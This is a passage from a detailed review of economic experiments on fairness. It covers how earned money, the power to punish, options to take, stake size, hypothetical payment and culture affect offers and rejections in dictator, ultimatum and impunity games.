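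The effect of earning appears in more than one laboratory. In *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022) pooled many dictator experiments and found that people give more when they have not earned the money.

Cherry and colleagues showed that the standard prediction can be almost exactly right about what dictators do, but the 95 percent doesn't prove that dictators care only about money once an experimenter removes every distraction. Earning the money can also change what people think is fair. Many people who think that two strangers should share a windfall also think that someone who has worked for money may keep it, and they could follow both rules without being selfish.

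### Why proposers changed less

Proposers and dictators who won the quiz in the sale game can be compared directly, because the description and the way of earning the role were the same for both. The setting had made proposers much less generous, but around two in five still offered $4 or more, compared with only one of 24 dictators.

A proposer who feels entitled to $9 still loses it if the responder rejects the offer, so the setting can lower offers only as far as proposers expect responders to accept less. In a dictator game, the dictator's own view of what is fair is enough to lower the offer. Secrecy also seems to matter less when the other player can refuse, since Bolton and Zwick found that hiding ultimatum choices from the experimenter had a much smaller effect than removing the responder's power to punish.

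This makes it harder to use dictator gifts to work out how much of an ultimatum offer is due to caution. Suppose the average proposer offers $4.50 out of $10. Subtracting the average Iowa dictator's gift leaves $2.17 that would be due to the responder's power to refuse. Subtracting the average gift from the first double-blind dictators at Arizona leaves $3.58. Neither figure holds for people in general, because each depends on how the dictators got their role, what they read and who could see their choice.

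## Games without punishment and games that allow taking

Subtracting dictators' gifts from proposers' offers would measure caution better if the two games differed only in the responder's power to punish. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick came close to isolating that difference in an experiment published in 1995. They compared an ultimatum game with an otherwise identical impunity game, in which the responder may refuse their own share but the proposer keeps theirs regardless.

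### Taking away the threat

Bolton and colleagues describe the design. Ten proposers and ten responders played ten rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. In each round the proposer divided $4 by choosing either an equal split or one particular unequal split. The unequal split came in five versions, which the players went through twice:

| Proposer keeps | Responder gets | What choosing the equal split costs the proposer | What refusing costs the responder, per dollar the proposer loses |
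|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 | $1.80 | $0.20 | 82 cents |
| $2.60 | $1.40 | $0.60 | 54 cents |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 33 cents |
| $3.40 | $0.60 | $1.40 | 18 cents |
| $3.80 | $0.20 | $1.80 | 5 cents |

One group played this as an ordinary ultimatum game. Another group played the same game under a procedure that kept the experimenter from learning who made which choice. The last group played the impunity game, and the experimenter could see every choice. The last column of the table doesn't apply to the impunity group, because a responder who refused an unequal split lost money but did not reduce the proposer's payoff.

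The standard prediction for all three groups is that the proposer picks the unequal split and the responder accepts it. In the last five rounds, this happened in 30 percent of the ordinary ultimatum games, 46 percent of the unobserved ones and 100 percent of the impunity games.

If proposers share mainly because the experimenter is watching, hiding their choices should make them much more selfish, and impunity players should behave like ordinary ultimatum players, since the experimenter can watch both. If proposers share because they fear punishment, they should be more selfish in the impunity game, and secrecy should matter little. The results fit the second explanation much better. Removing the threat of punishment raised equilibrium play by 70 percentage points, while hiding the choices raised it by 16.

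The experiment was too small to show whether being watched has a modest effect. With ten games per round, 30 and 46 percent are 15 and 23 games out of 50, and the same few people played all of them, so the gap could easily be chance.

Proposers in Iowa might have offered more than dictators simply because a person who has to be asked seems to deserve a better share. The impunity game also helps test this explanation, because its responders could still accept or refuse their own money. Proposers took the larger share every time, even when an equal split would have cost them only 20 cents, so being asked seems to do little to raise a responder's share when the responder cannot hurt the proposer.

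### Why did the impunity players give so little?

This result was hard to reconcile with the behavior of the Iowa dictators, most of whom gave something, most commonly $3 out of $10. Neither group faced punishment, and the experimenter could see both groups' choices. Bolton and Zwick's proposers left the other player the minimum, whether that was 5 percent or 45 percent of the total.

Bolton and colleagues thought the number of rounds might be responsible. They got the idea from television appeals that ask viewers to sponsor one child instead of helping a large group. A donor may find it worthwhile to give $3 to one person but not 30 cents to each of ten people. But their Penn State dictators gave about as much in total over ten $1 games as in one $10 game.

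That result suggested a different answer, that people decide how much to give over the whole session. An impunity proposer who chose the unequal split every time still left $10 of the $40 available over the session, or 25 percent, because the rules allowed nothing lower. The Penn State dictators chose to give only 13.5 percent on average, so if people do decide this way, most of the impunity players had already left more than they wanted to. None of the ten impunity players left appreciably more than 25 percent, and the proportion of Penn State dictators who did so was not significantly higher (p = 0.35).

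Ten people are too few for a strong test, and the explanation fits the Iowa results less well. If the Iowa dictators gave whole dollars, 12 of the 24 gave $3 or more. Ten people from a population like that would all give 25 percent or less only about one time in a thousand. Something else must have made the Iowa dictators more generous. The wording is again an obvious candidate, since Bolton and Zwick simply told their players to choose between boxes of payments.

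### Refusing at one's own expense

In Bolton and Zwick's impunity game, refusing an offer costs the proposer nothing. No responder refused one in the last five rounds, not even an offer of 20 cents, as we would expect if people refuse low offers to punish the proposer. But other experimenters have found that many responders refuse even when the proposer loses nothing.

In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues report that 60 to 70 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and 30 to 40 percent did in the impunity game. They also ran a private version of the impunity game, in which the proposer never learned of the rejection, and the rejection rate was about the same. Responders who rejected offers in the private version gave up their own money, made the outcome more unequal, and could not let the proposer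 know they were angry.

Yamagishi and colleagues explain this by proposing that emotions work as a commitment. Someone who reliably refuses insulting offers, however much money they lose, gets a reputation that discourages other people from making them. Anger keeps such a person consistent by making them ignore the immediate consequences, even when nobody will find out. *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* reports that 15 people in a brain scanner refused unfair offers at a similar rate, about 45 percent.

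Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*. They had 156 students at Utrecht University play 48 rounds with changing partners, alternating between blocks of ultimatum games and blocks of impunity games. The proposer could offer half or 20 percent. Only the responder knew which game they were playing, so proposers could not make more unfair offers when it was safe. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

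Refusals in the impunity game give a rough idea of the share of ultimatum rejections that have nothing to do with punishing the proposer. That share is about half in Yamagishi and colleagues' data and about a fifth in the Utrecht data. Both experiments found more rejections in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game, which indicates that punishment matters. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making*, a brain-imaging study, found the same difference.

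Yamagishi and colleagues thought Bolton and Zwick had seen so few refusals because their instructions avoided the words "accept" and "reject". This cannot be the whole explanation, since the Utrecht instructions used those words. Buskens and colleagues object that the earlier studies used preset offers or asked people in advance what they would refuse, and that responders may have doubted whether their choices affected a real proposer. This is a reasonable concern about the ultimatum results, but it's not clear why such doubts would make people refuse more in a game where the proposer's money was never at risk. The Utrecht design may also have lowered refusals, because participants kept switching between the two games and were often reminded that refusing takes money from the proposer in only one of them.

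Whether the proposer learns of a rejection may also matter. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* found some rejections in private and significantly more in public, whereas Yamagishi and colleagues found no such difference. At Utrecht, proposers saw only their total earnings at the end, so responders could not send them a message by refusing an offer in the impunity game.

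The Utrecht responders said afterwards that unfair offers had made them angrier in the impunity game, where they could do nothing about the offer, than in the ultimatum game. The average was only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, however, and they usually took the money. Electrodes on some responders' faces recorded slightly more frowning after unfair offers, but frowning did not predict rejection. Anger alone therefore doesn't seem to make most people refuse. It may still be part of the reason they want to punish, but they may act on it only when refusing would punish the proposer.

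Responders may also reject unfair offers to avoid accepting a lower status. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012) proposes this after finding that people who rejected unfair offers were no more cooperative or generous in other games. That finding is difficult to reconcile with one from Utrecht, where responders who placed more value on other people's payoffs in a separate test rejected 46 percent of unfair ultimatum offers, compared with 27 percent among the more self-interested.

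In an impunity game, a proposer who wants only money can ignore all of these motives. Buskens and colleagues cite another experiment, Güth and Huck's *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship* (1997), in which proposers in this game often made unfair offers and responders hardly ever refused them.

### Letting dictators take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested how dictators behave when they can take money as well as give it. List gave both students in each pair $5 and the dictator another $5. In the baseline, dictators could give the recipient any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. In a second treatment, they could instead take $1 from the recipient, and in a third they could either give or take up to $5. A fourth treatment had the same options as the third, but the students first earned the money by sorting mail for half an hour, $10 for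 dictators and $5 for recipients.

| What dictators could do | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding one option halved the proportion of dictators who gave. Those who still gave were about as generous as before, with average gifts of 31 to 42 percent of the $5 in every treatment. When dictators could take up to $5, at least half took $4.50 or more.

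This is a problem for any theory in which people have a favourite division of the money. Suppose a dictator in the baseline gives $1.50, leaving the dictator with $8.50 and the recipient with $6.50. Someone who gives up money to make the recipient better off should not want to make the recipient worse off, so the option to take $1 should not tempt them. It certainly should not lead them to give nothing, since they could already do that in the baseline.

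Yet some people seem to have done that. List's averages imply that about ten of the 46 dictators, or 22 percent, took the dollar. The proportion of givers fell by 36 percentage points, so takers can account for only part of the fall, and the rest would be people who neither gave nor took. This estimate is rough because the baseline had only 24 dictators, but it suggests that the option to take changed how people felt about giving nothing.

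Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, independently reached a similar conclusion. In the treatment closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two, and the chance to take made them less willing to give. List learned of this treatment only after running his own experiment.

A 2013 replication by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues found that the proportion of givers fell from 74 to 34 percent when dictators could also take, according to Abraham and Krčál's *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out* (2026).

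### Hints or preferences?

Bardsley considers two explanations and prefers the view that gifts are partly an artefact of the experiment. A person in authority hands a student some money and asks how much they would like to pass on. The only possible action is to give, so the student reasonably concludes that the experiment is about giving. Adding an option to take removes that hint or replaces it with a different one. It might even suggest that all the money is the student's to use as they like.

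Alternatively, people may care about behaving decently but judge what is decent by what else they could have done. Keeping the whole $5 is the most selfish choice in the baseline, but it is in the middle when taking is possible, so a dictator who makes it can feel that they have left the recipient alone. List similarly says that the taking options give dictators the "moral authority" to give nothing.

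If people give in dictator games because they are responding to hints from experimenters, the games provide little evidence about generosity outside the laboratory. But if people's preferences depend on their options, donations should also shift when a charity changes the list of amounts that donors can choose from.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict fewer gifts when taking is possible. The treatment with earned money helps somewhat. It had the same options as the third treatment, and therefore any hint they contained, but 31 of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took and only 13 took anything. This suggests that people also had views about who owned the money, although sorting mail could have changed what they thought the experimenter expected. The online study in which stated expectations had no detectable effect on gifts also counts somewhat against the first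 explanation, but a set of options may be a more persuasive hint than a sentence in the instructions.

Abraham and Krčál looked at expectations more directly, with 144 pairs of students in Brno, Czech Republic. Dictators started with €15 and recipients with €5. In two treatments a random device decided whether the game went ahead, and in the other two the recipient decided whether to enter. They thought letting recipients decide would make the game more like real life, where people often ask for help before anyone offers it, and that dictators would then pay less attention to the options.

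| | Gave something, giving only | Gave something, taking allowed | Change in average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random device decides | 64% | 42% | −€1.51 |
| Recipient decides | 50% | 43% | −€1.99 |

When taking was allowed, the proportion of givers fell by 22 percentage points if the recipient was passive (p = 0.057) and by 7 if the recipient chose to enter (p = 0.366). Abraham and Krčál take this as suggestive evidence that the taking option matters less when the recipient chooses to enter. The evidence is weak because the difference between the two falls was not significant. The average transfer fell slightly more when recipients had chosen to enter.

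Their results on beliefs are more informative. Dictators guessed how much recipients expected from them, and with passive recipients the average guess fell from a gift of about €1 to a loss of about 70 cents once taking was allowed (p < 0.001). So the options change what dictators think other people expect. But the dictators guessed after choosing, and someone who has just taken a recipient's money has a motive to believe the recipient expected it.

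### When the same division is called taking

In some experiments, "taking" refers to a different change. In the taking game, or gangster game, the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much of it to take. Taking $7 of a recipient's $10 leads to the same division as giving $3 out of one's own $10. This game changes who starts with the money but, unlike List's game, adds no new divisions to choose from.

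Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 such experiments with 7,262 offers, excluding games like List's. On average, dictators left recipients 35.5 percent of the money in taking games and 27.5 percent in ordinary dictator games. Describing the choice as taking therefore makes people more generous, even though adding an option to take makes them less generous.

The two results are compatible if people consider taking worse than failing to give. In the gangster game, a dictator who wants all the money has to take it from somebody, and some are reluctant to do that. In List's game, a dictator who keeps their own money has avoided the worse action and may feel that this is enough. Flage cites a 2018 experiment by Korenok, Millner and Razzolini that supports this idea. Most dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with the same possible payoffs, and would give up a substantial part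 of their money to avoid having to take.

Inertia could also explain Flage's result, since leaving the money where it is favours the dictator in one game and the recipient in the other. Inertia would not explain why List's dictators gave less, because neither player's starting amount changed across his first three treatments.

Describing the dictator's choice as taking rather than giving has a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment would need roughly 230 dictators in each version of the game to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that size, and most experiments in Flage's review had far fewer. Small samples probably explain much of the disagreement among the experiments, many of which found no significant effect and a few of which found that recipients did worse in the taking game.

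## Larger stakes and imaginary stakes

Most of the experiments so far used pies of $20 or less, so people may have been fair only because it cost them little. Someone who rejects $1 out of $10 gives up very little to punish a greedy proposer, and might not reject $1 million out of $10 million. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, takes a version of this argument from the economist Lester Telser, who based it on the law of demand. Fairness costs more as the pie grows, so people should be less fair. Imaginary money is the opposite extreme, since being fair with it costs nothing.

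### Pies worth days or months of wages

Large pies are expensive, so several researchers ran their experiments in low-wage countries. Cameron worked with students at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in 1994. Everyone played two rounds of the ultimatum game with different partners. The first pie was always 5,000 rupiah, which bought about as much as $10 to $15 did in the United States. The second was 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000 rupiah, and players learned of any increase only when the second round began. The largest pie, a little under $100, was about three times what the average participant spent in a month.

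| Second pie (rupiah) | Pairs | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29 | 40% | 69% |
| 40,000 | 35 | 45% | 91% |
| 200,000 | 37 | 42% | 90% |

Offers did not fall as the pie grew. If anything, very low offers became rarer. In the session with the largest pie, nine proposers offered less than 20 percent in the first round and only three did in the second.

Responders accepted more often when the pie was large, although one man turned down 41,000 rupiah, roughly what he spent in a month. Acceptances rose partly because responders got fewer insulting offers. For offers of the same share of the pie, Cameron estimated that responders were 17 percentage points more likely to accept with 200,000 rupiah than with 5,000 (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence on its own, and a test of all three pies together found no significant difference (p = 0.18). A 1995 draft by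 Cameron had concluded that responders were just as willing to reject offers at high stakes.

Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, got clearer results by having people play more rounds. In the Slovak Republic, 82 pairs of players divided sums of 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Everyone played ten rounds in the same role, each with a different anonymous partner. The table gives the share of offers that responders rejected.

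| Offer | 60 crowns | 300 crowns | 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 39.5% | 41% (11 of 27) | 10% (3 of 31) | 0% (0 of 13) |
| 40 to 44.5% | 24% (14 of 59) | 13% (9 of 72) | 5% (4 of 81) |
| 45 to 49.5% | 10% (5 of 52) | 5% (4 of 75) | 0% (0 of 15) |
| All offers | 17% (41 of 240) | 12% (40 of 330) | 9% (22 of 250) |

The bottom row understates the effect of the stakes, because about a third of all offers were for half the pie or more, and responders hardly ever rejected those at any stake. The stakes matter most for moderately unfair offers. Slonim and Roth's statistical model predicts that responders would reject an offer of 25 percent about 78 percent of the time with the smallest pie and 33 percent with the largest. For an offer of 5 percent, it predicts that nearly everyone would reject, whatever the size of the pie.

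Earlier experiments had mostly missed this effect, and Slonim and Roth would have missed it too if they had stopped after one round. In the first round, responders rejected 3 of 14 offers below half with the smallest pie, 1 of 20 with the middle one and 4 of 15 with the largest. To check whether one round could have been enough, they simulated 500 data sets in which the stakes had the effect they had estimated. Their test detected the difference less than 5 percent of the time when it used only the first round, no better than the rate of false alarms. When it used all ten rounds, it always detected the difference between the smallest and largest pies.

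Some responders still rejected offers when the stakes were high. Three people rejected offers of 40 percent of the largest pie, each giving up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages.

Proposers rarely make very low offers, so *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in northeast India designed to encourage such offers. The stakes were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees. A day's wage was about 100 rupees, so the largest stake equalled about 200 days' pay. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the study, one of 24 responders rejected an offer at the highest stake, compared with more than a quarter at one of the lower stakes.

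Andersen and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that rejection rates approach zero as stakes rise. The evidence that rejection rates fall is convincing, particularly alongside the Slovak results. The exact rate is less certain, because one rejection in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as 21 percent. Offers also fell as the stakes rose, but the design had encouraged proposers to make low offers, so their behavior is a poor guide to what others would do.

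### Why offers stay high when rejections fall

If responders accept low offers more often when the pie is large, a proposer who wants to earn the most should offer a smaller share of it. At the Slovak rejection rates in the table, offering 40 percent earns an average of 46 percent of the smallest pie (60 crowns) and 57 percent of the largest (1,500 crowns). An equal split earns almost exactly half of either, so a proposer does better to offer half of the smallest pie but 40 percent of the largest.

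But proposers can't see these rates. They learn only whether one person accepted one offer, and someone who always offers half never learns whether a lower offer would be accepted. In Slonim and Roth's experiment, first-round offers averaged 45, 46 and 42 percent for the three pies, with no significant differences. Over ten rounds, offers stayed about the same with the smallest pie and fell with the middle one. With the largest pie, most proposers lowered their offers, but a few who had started very low raised theirs, so the average hardly fell.

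Slonim and Roth also compared only the proposers whose first offer was at least 35 percent, and found that offers fell significantly more with each of the two larger pies than with the smallest. This comparison is a little unfair because nobody started below 35 percent with the smallest pie, so the rule removed proposers only from the other two groups. The proposers left in those groups had started relatively high, and some would probably have lowered their offers anyway.

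Risk is another reason for caution. A responder chooses between a certain sum and nothing, and with a larger pie they give up more by refusing. A proposer who lowers an offer is gambling, and a larger pie raises both the possible loss and the possible gain.

Suppose a proposer can offer either half, which the responder is sure to accept, or 30 percent. With $10, the responder accepts the lower offer 70 percent of the time, so the proposer earns $4.90 on average from it and $5 from an equal split. With $1,000, the responder accepts the lower offer 85 percent of the time, so the proposer earns $595 on average from it and a certain $500 from an equal split. Many people would still take the certain $500, and so would offer half in both games, even if they wanted only money and knew that responders were more lenient when the stakes were larger.

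Cameron suggests this explanation for the Indonesian offers. It holds only if people become less willing to take a gamble when all its payoffs are multiplied by the same number, a pattern economists call increasing partial risk aversion. Cameron cites an experiment in rural India that found this pattern with high stakes.

When there is more money to divide, a fair offer costs the proposer more, but it also protects more money from rejection. Steady offers at high stakes are therefore poor evidence that proposers will pay a lot to be fair.

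### Dictators with more to lose

Dictators' gifts carry no such risk, so they are a better test of whether people are generous only when it costs them little. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 comparisons of smaller and larger pies from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants. They excluded experiments with imaginary or earned money, and those in which responders did not know the size of the pie.

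| | Comparisons | Fall in offers with larger pies (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 13 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| Dictator game | 18 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.27 |

Stake size has practically no effect on ultimatum offers and a small but significant effect on dictators' gifts. The effect on gifts is 0.15 standard deviations, or about 26 cents out of $10 if gifts vary as much as they did among the $10 dictators at Iowa. The difference between the two games was not significant (p = 0.16), so it is not yet clear that stakes matter more to dictators than to proposers.

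The pooled figure for dictators mixes some very different comparisons. In one experiment the larger pie was 1.75 times the smaller, and in another it was 100 times as large. Larney and colleagues found that gifts tended to fall more when the gap between the pies was wider, and estimated the fall, in standard deviations, as

*d* = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(larger pie ÷ smaller pie).

Doubling the pie gives 0.025, or less than 5 cents out of $10, so it is unsurprising given the later evidence that Forsythe and colleagues did not find a difference between $5 and $10. Multiplying the pie by 100 gives 0.44, or about 78 cents out of $10. By this estimate, the Iowa dictators, who gave 23 percent of $10, would still give about 15 or 16 percent of $1,000.

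This is a rough extrapolation, because few researchers have run dictator games with large sums. The larger pie in a typical dictator comparison was $20, compared with $100 in the ultimatum game. The relationship between the gap in stakes and the fall in gifts is uncertain (p = 0.09, or 0.045 in a one-tailed test), and the experiment with the widest gap had few participants. Andreas Leibbrandt and colleagues ran that experiment in Bangladesh, where 45 dictators divided either 100 taka, about a day's wages, or 10,000 taka. Gifts were 1.1 standard deviations lower with the larger pie. But when another 45 people decided how much to take from the recipient instead, the larger pie made almost no difference.

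Small samples may also have hidden an effect of stakes. Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks (2005) raised the pie from $10 to $100 and found no statistically significant effect in either game. Larney and colleagues calculate that offers fell by about a third of a standard deviation in both games. With only about 40 people in each comparison, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance, but the experiment provides little evidence that stakes do not matter.

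### Real, unlikely and imaginary pounds

Dictators at Iowa gave less when the money was real. In 2024, an early version of *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2026) seemed to contradict this, reporting no difference in average gifts. The published version adds two experiments that make the findings less clear-cut.

In the first experiment, 1,195 people in the United Kingdom divided £1 online with an anonymous partner. For 380 people the money was real, 406 had a one in ten chance that it would be real, and 409 were told that the payment was hypothetical. Everyone decided as dictator, knowing they had a 50 percent chance of being the recipient instead.

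The average gift was about 42 percent in all three groups, and more than 60 percent of people gave exactly half. Hypothetical choices were less erratic than real ones, although Brañas-Garza and colleagues had expected them to be more erratic because nothing depended on them. Gifts of 40p to 60p were about 10 percentage points more common with hypothetical money than with real money, and gifts of the whole pound were about 3 points less common. The proportion who gave nothing did not differ significantly.

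They repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants. This time the people with real money gave an average of £1.57, or 31 percent. Those with hypothetical money gave £2.05, and those with a one in ten chance of payment gave £2.12. Real payment made people significantly more selfish, but a small chance of payment did not.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that £1 is too little for people to care whether it is real. A one in ten chance of £5 is worth only 50p on average, so it should have no effect either. This explanation fits the results from all six groups, but the £1 and £5 experiments were almost four years apart. The later participants were older, with an average age of 45 compared with 32, and fewer were women. They also went straight to the dictator game, while the earlier group had first completed other tasks about money. These differences don't affect the comparison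 between real and imaginary payment within the £5 experiment, but they, rather than the larger sum, might explain why real payment had an effect there and not in the £1 experiment.

There is also some evidence against the idea that a one in ten chance of payment counts for little. *Do monetary incentives matter for identifying social preferences?* (Fehr, Senn and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2018 experiment by Sophie Clot and colleagues in which dictators divided $10. They behaved much the same whether they were sure to be paid or had a one in ten chance. Those dividing hypothetical money made fewer selfish choices and more equal ones, as at Iowa.

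### Do people know that the money is imaginary?

The third British experiment tested whether people understand what "hypothetical" means. Another 299 participants divided £5 that nobody would receive. Before choosing, they estimated how likely it was that they or the other person would get real money.

| How the instructions described the money | Average estimated chance of real payment | Share who expected no payment | Average gift |
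|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing it | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% | £1.64 |
| The money is "not real" | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

If most people in an unpaid group think they may be paid, comparing them with a paid group will understate the effect of money. This could explain why some experiments find little difference between the two. People who read the clearest instructions gave 39p more than those who read the word "hypothetical" (p = 0.01), as we would expect if some of the second group were trying to keep money they hoped to receive.

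Brañas-Garza and colleagues go further and say that people behaved exactly as one would predict from their beliefs about payment. The evidence is thin. Only 18 people were certain the money was real, and they gave less than the others, but not significantly less.

The table also gives a reason to doubt the £5 result. People who read that payments were hypothetical gave £1.64 here, while those who read the same in the experiment two weeks earlier gave £2.05. That 41p gap is nearly as large as the 48p difference between real and hypothetical money. Asking how likely payment was may have reminded people that the money could be real, or the two groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the effect of paying £5 needs another test with more than about 100 people in each group.

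### Larger samples

*Incentivization matters* (Grech, Nax and Soos, 2022) reanalyzed the data from Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, in which paid dictators gave 1.0 percentage point less than unpaid ones, a difference that was not significant. Grech, Nax and Soos corrected 286 standard errors and 10 averages, which raised the difference to 1.8 points. They also added information about whether people played one role or both, and accounting for this raised the difference to 3.4 points, which was significant.

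The roles can hide the effect of payment. In designs where everyone both gave and received, people gave about 5 percentage points less than in the standard game. If paid and unpaid experiments use such designs at different rates, a simple comparison will mix the two effects. Grech and colleagues could adjust only for recorded differences, so their estimate is less secure than one from a large experiment that assigns payment at random.

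A group of economists mainly based in Zurich has since run one as a registered report, which means that a journal accepted the plan before the researchers had any results. In the registration of *Do monetary incentives matter for identifying social preferences?*, Epper (2025) set a target of 3,000 people broadly representative of the US population by age and gender. A third would make hypothetical choices, a third would have low stakes and a third would have stakes five times as high.

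The task was broader than a dictator game. In each of twelve situations, participants chose among seven ways to divide money between themselves and a stranger. In some situations they could give up money to help the stranger, and in others to make the stranger poorer.

Fehr, Senn and colleagues (2025), in *How do monetary incentives affect the measurement of social preferences?*, report that neither payment nor the size of the stakes had much effect on people's typical choices. Payment also made little difference to which types of preference they found in the population. But hypothetical choices led them to overestimate how strongly people cared about others' payoffs, and made those estimates less precise.

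The lower precision is compatible with the British finding that hypothetical gifts cluster more tightly around half, because many people can give the same answer to a single question and still be inconsistent over twelve.

Payment can matter a great deal in other tasks. In *Bringing It All Back Home*, Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested a representative sample of 3,000 Americans online. In one task, people thought of a number from 1 to 10, saw a random number, and said whether the two matched. If everyone answered honestly, about 10 percent would report a match. Nineteen percent claimed a match when bonuses were hypothetical, and 31 percent did when they had a one in ten chance of being paid, with an extra $10 for claiming a match.

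The study had no ultimatum or dictator game, so it is not direct evidence about sharing. It does show that people can look more honest when honesty costs them no money, much as dictators can look more generous when the stakes are imaginary. A one in ten chance of payment was enough to change behaviour here, perhaps because the bonus was larger than the £5 in the British experiment.

The Iowa finding that paid dictators give less than unpaid ones has therefore held up, at least when the sum is more than a token, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Estimates range from almost nothing at £1 to about 10 percentage points at £5.

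### Unpaid ultimatum games

There is much less evidence on the effect of payment in the ultimatum game. Fehr and colleagues note in their 2024 plan that the Iowa experiment found no significant effect of payment on ultimatum offers, but had little statistical power. The unpaid offers had also changed between April and September, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Larney and colleagues left out unpaid games, and Grech and colleagues used data only from dictator games.

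Cameron's experiment in Indonesia helps a little, because it included 40 pairs who divided an imaginary 5,000 rupiah and then an imaginary 200,000. Offers from the imaginary 200,000 averaged 40 percent, close to the 42 percent for real money, but varied more. Responders accepted only 55 percent of these offers, compared with 90 percent when the same sum was real. Increasing the imaginary pie fortyfold did not significantly change how often they rejected offers, which makes sense because they lost nothing by turning down imaginary money, whatever the amount.

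Cameron tested so few pairs that she could easily have missed a modest effect on offers, but the effect on rejections was large enough to detect. Experimenters who ask people which offers they would refuse, without paying them, are therefore likely to overestimate how often people would refuse real money.

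## The same games in other countries and small societies

Experimenters ran games with large pies in Indonesia, Slovakia and India mainly because wages there were low. Others have gone abroad to find out whether people in different places bargain differently. That is hard to test because sessions in different countries usually also differ in language, currency and experimenter, and any of these could change the offers.

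### Four cities

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) addressed this problem in ultimatum games in Israel, Yugoslavia, the United States and Japan. Players in every country divided 1,000 tokens, usually worth about $10, so round amounts in the local currency did not affect offers. They played ten rounds, with a different partner each time.

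The main safeguard was a second game, a market in which several buyers competed to buy from one seller. In theory, competition pushes the price up until the seller gets nearly all the gains, a split about as unequal as the standard prediction for the ultimatum game. Prices converged to that level in all four countries. If a clumsy translation or a careless experimenter had confused the players, the markets should have gone differently too. But a buyer who bids low in a market loses the sale, so a translation that made people slightly more generous, or easier to offend, could have changed the bargaining without changing the market.

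By the tenth round, the most common ultimatum offer was still half in the United States and Yugoslavia, but about 40 percent in Israel and between 40 and 45 percent in Japan. Responders did not reject more often where offers were lower. Roth and colleagues concluded that places differ in what people regard as an acceptable offer. If Israelis were simply tougher bargainers, they would have both offered less and rejected more, and more deals would have broken down.

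Proposers can learn from rejections what local responders consider acceptable, even if they don't share that view. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) note in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* that students' offers are usually close to the ones that would earn the most, given which offers responders reject. After several rounds, even a selfish proposer might therefore offer 40 percent in Jerusalem and half in Pittsburgh.

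The first-round results, from before the players had any experience, fit this explanation because responders rejected low offers more often. Henrich (2000), in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, reports that first offers averaged 36 percent in Jerusalem, where responders rejected a third of them, and 45 percent in Pittsburgh, where they rejected 22 percent.

In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner fitted a model of players' motives to the same experiments. They found that, on average, responders in all four countries placed a negative value on the proposer's earnings. Some willingness to punish therefore seems common to all four countries, even if people disagree about which offers deserve punishment.

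### An outlier in the Amazon

Nearly all the players in early cross-country studies were university students. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game in Camisea, a village of about 260 Machiguenga people in the Peruvian Amazon. Machiguenga families produce nearly all their own food, seldom cooperate with other families and almost never deal with strangers. The sum to be split was 20 soles, equal to 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired local people.

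Henrich explained the rules in Spanish, and a schoolteacher repeated them in Machiguenga. Players then had to answer practice questions, and he excluded several people who still could not answer them after more than half an hour. For comparison, he ran almost the same experiment with anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles. Like the Machiguenga players, they came from a community of about 70 adults who knew one another, and they divided $160, also about 2.3 days' pay.

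The students offered 48 percent on average, compared with 26 percent for the Machiguenga, whose most common offer was 15 percent. Ten of the 21 Machiguenga offers were below 20 percent, and responders rejected only one of those ten. Students reject offers of 20 percent about half the time. If the Machiguenga had rejected low offers at that rate, the chance of seeing at most one rejection in ten would have been about 1 percent.

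Several Machiguenga responders told Henrich that they would accept any amount. They seemed to think it was bad luck to be the responder. The few Machiguenga proposers who offered half had all had unusually close contact with Westerners, especially missionaries. They said that half was fair, although they were sure that others would accept less. In Los Angeles, by contrast, some proposers offered half because they worried that a responder might reject a lower offer.

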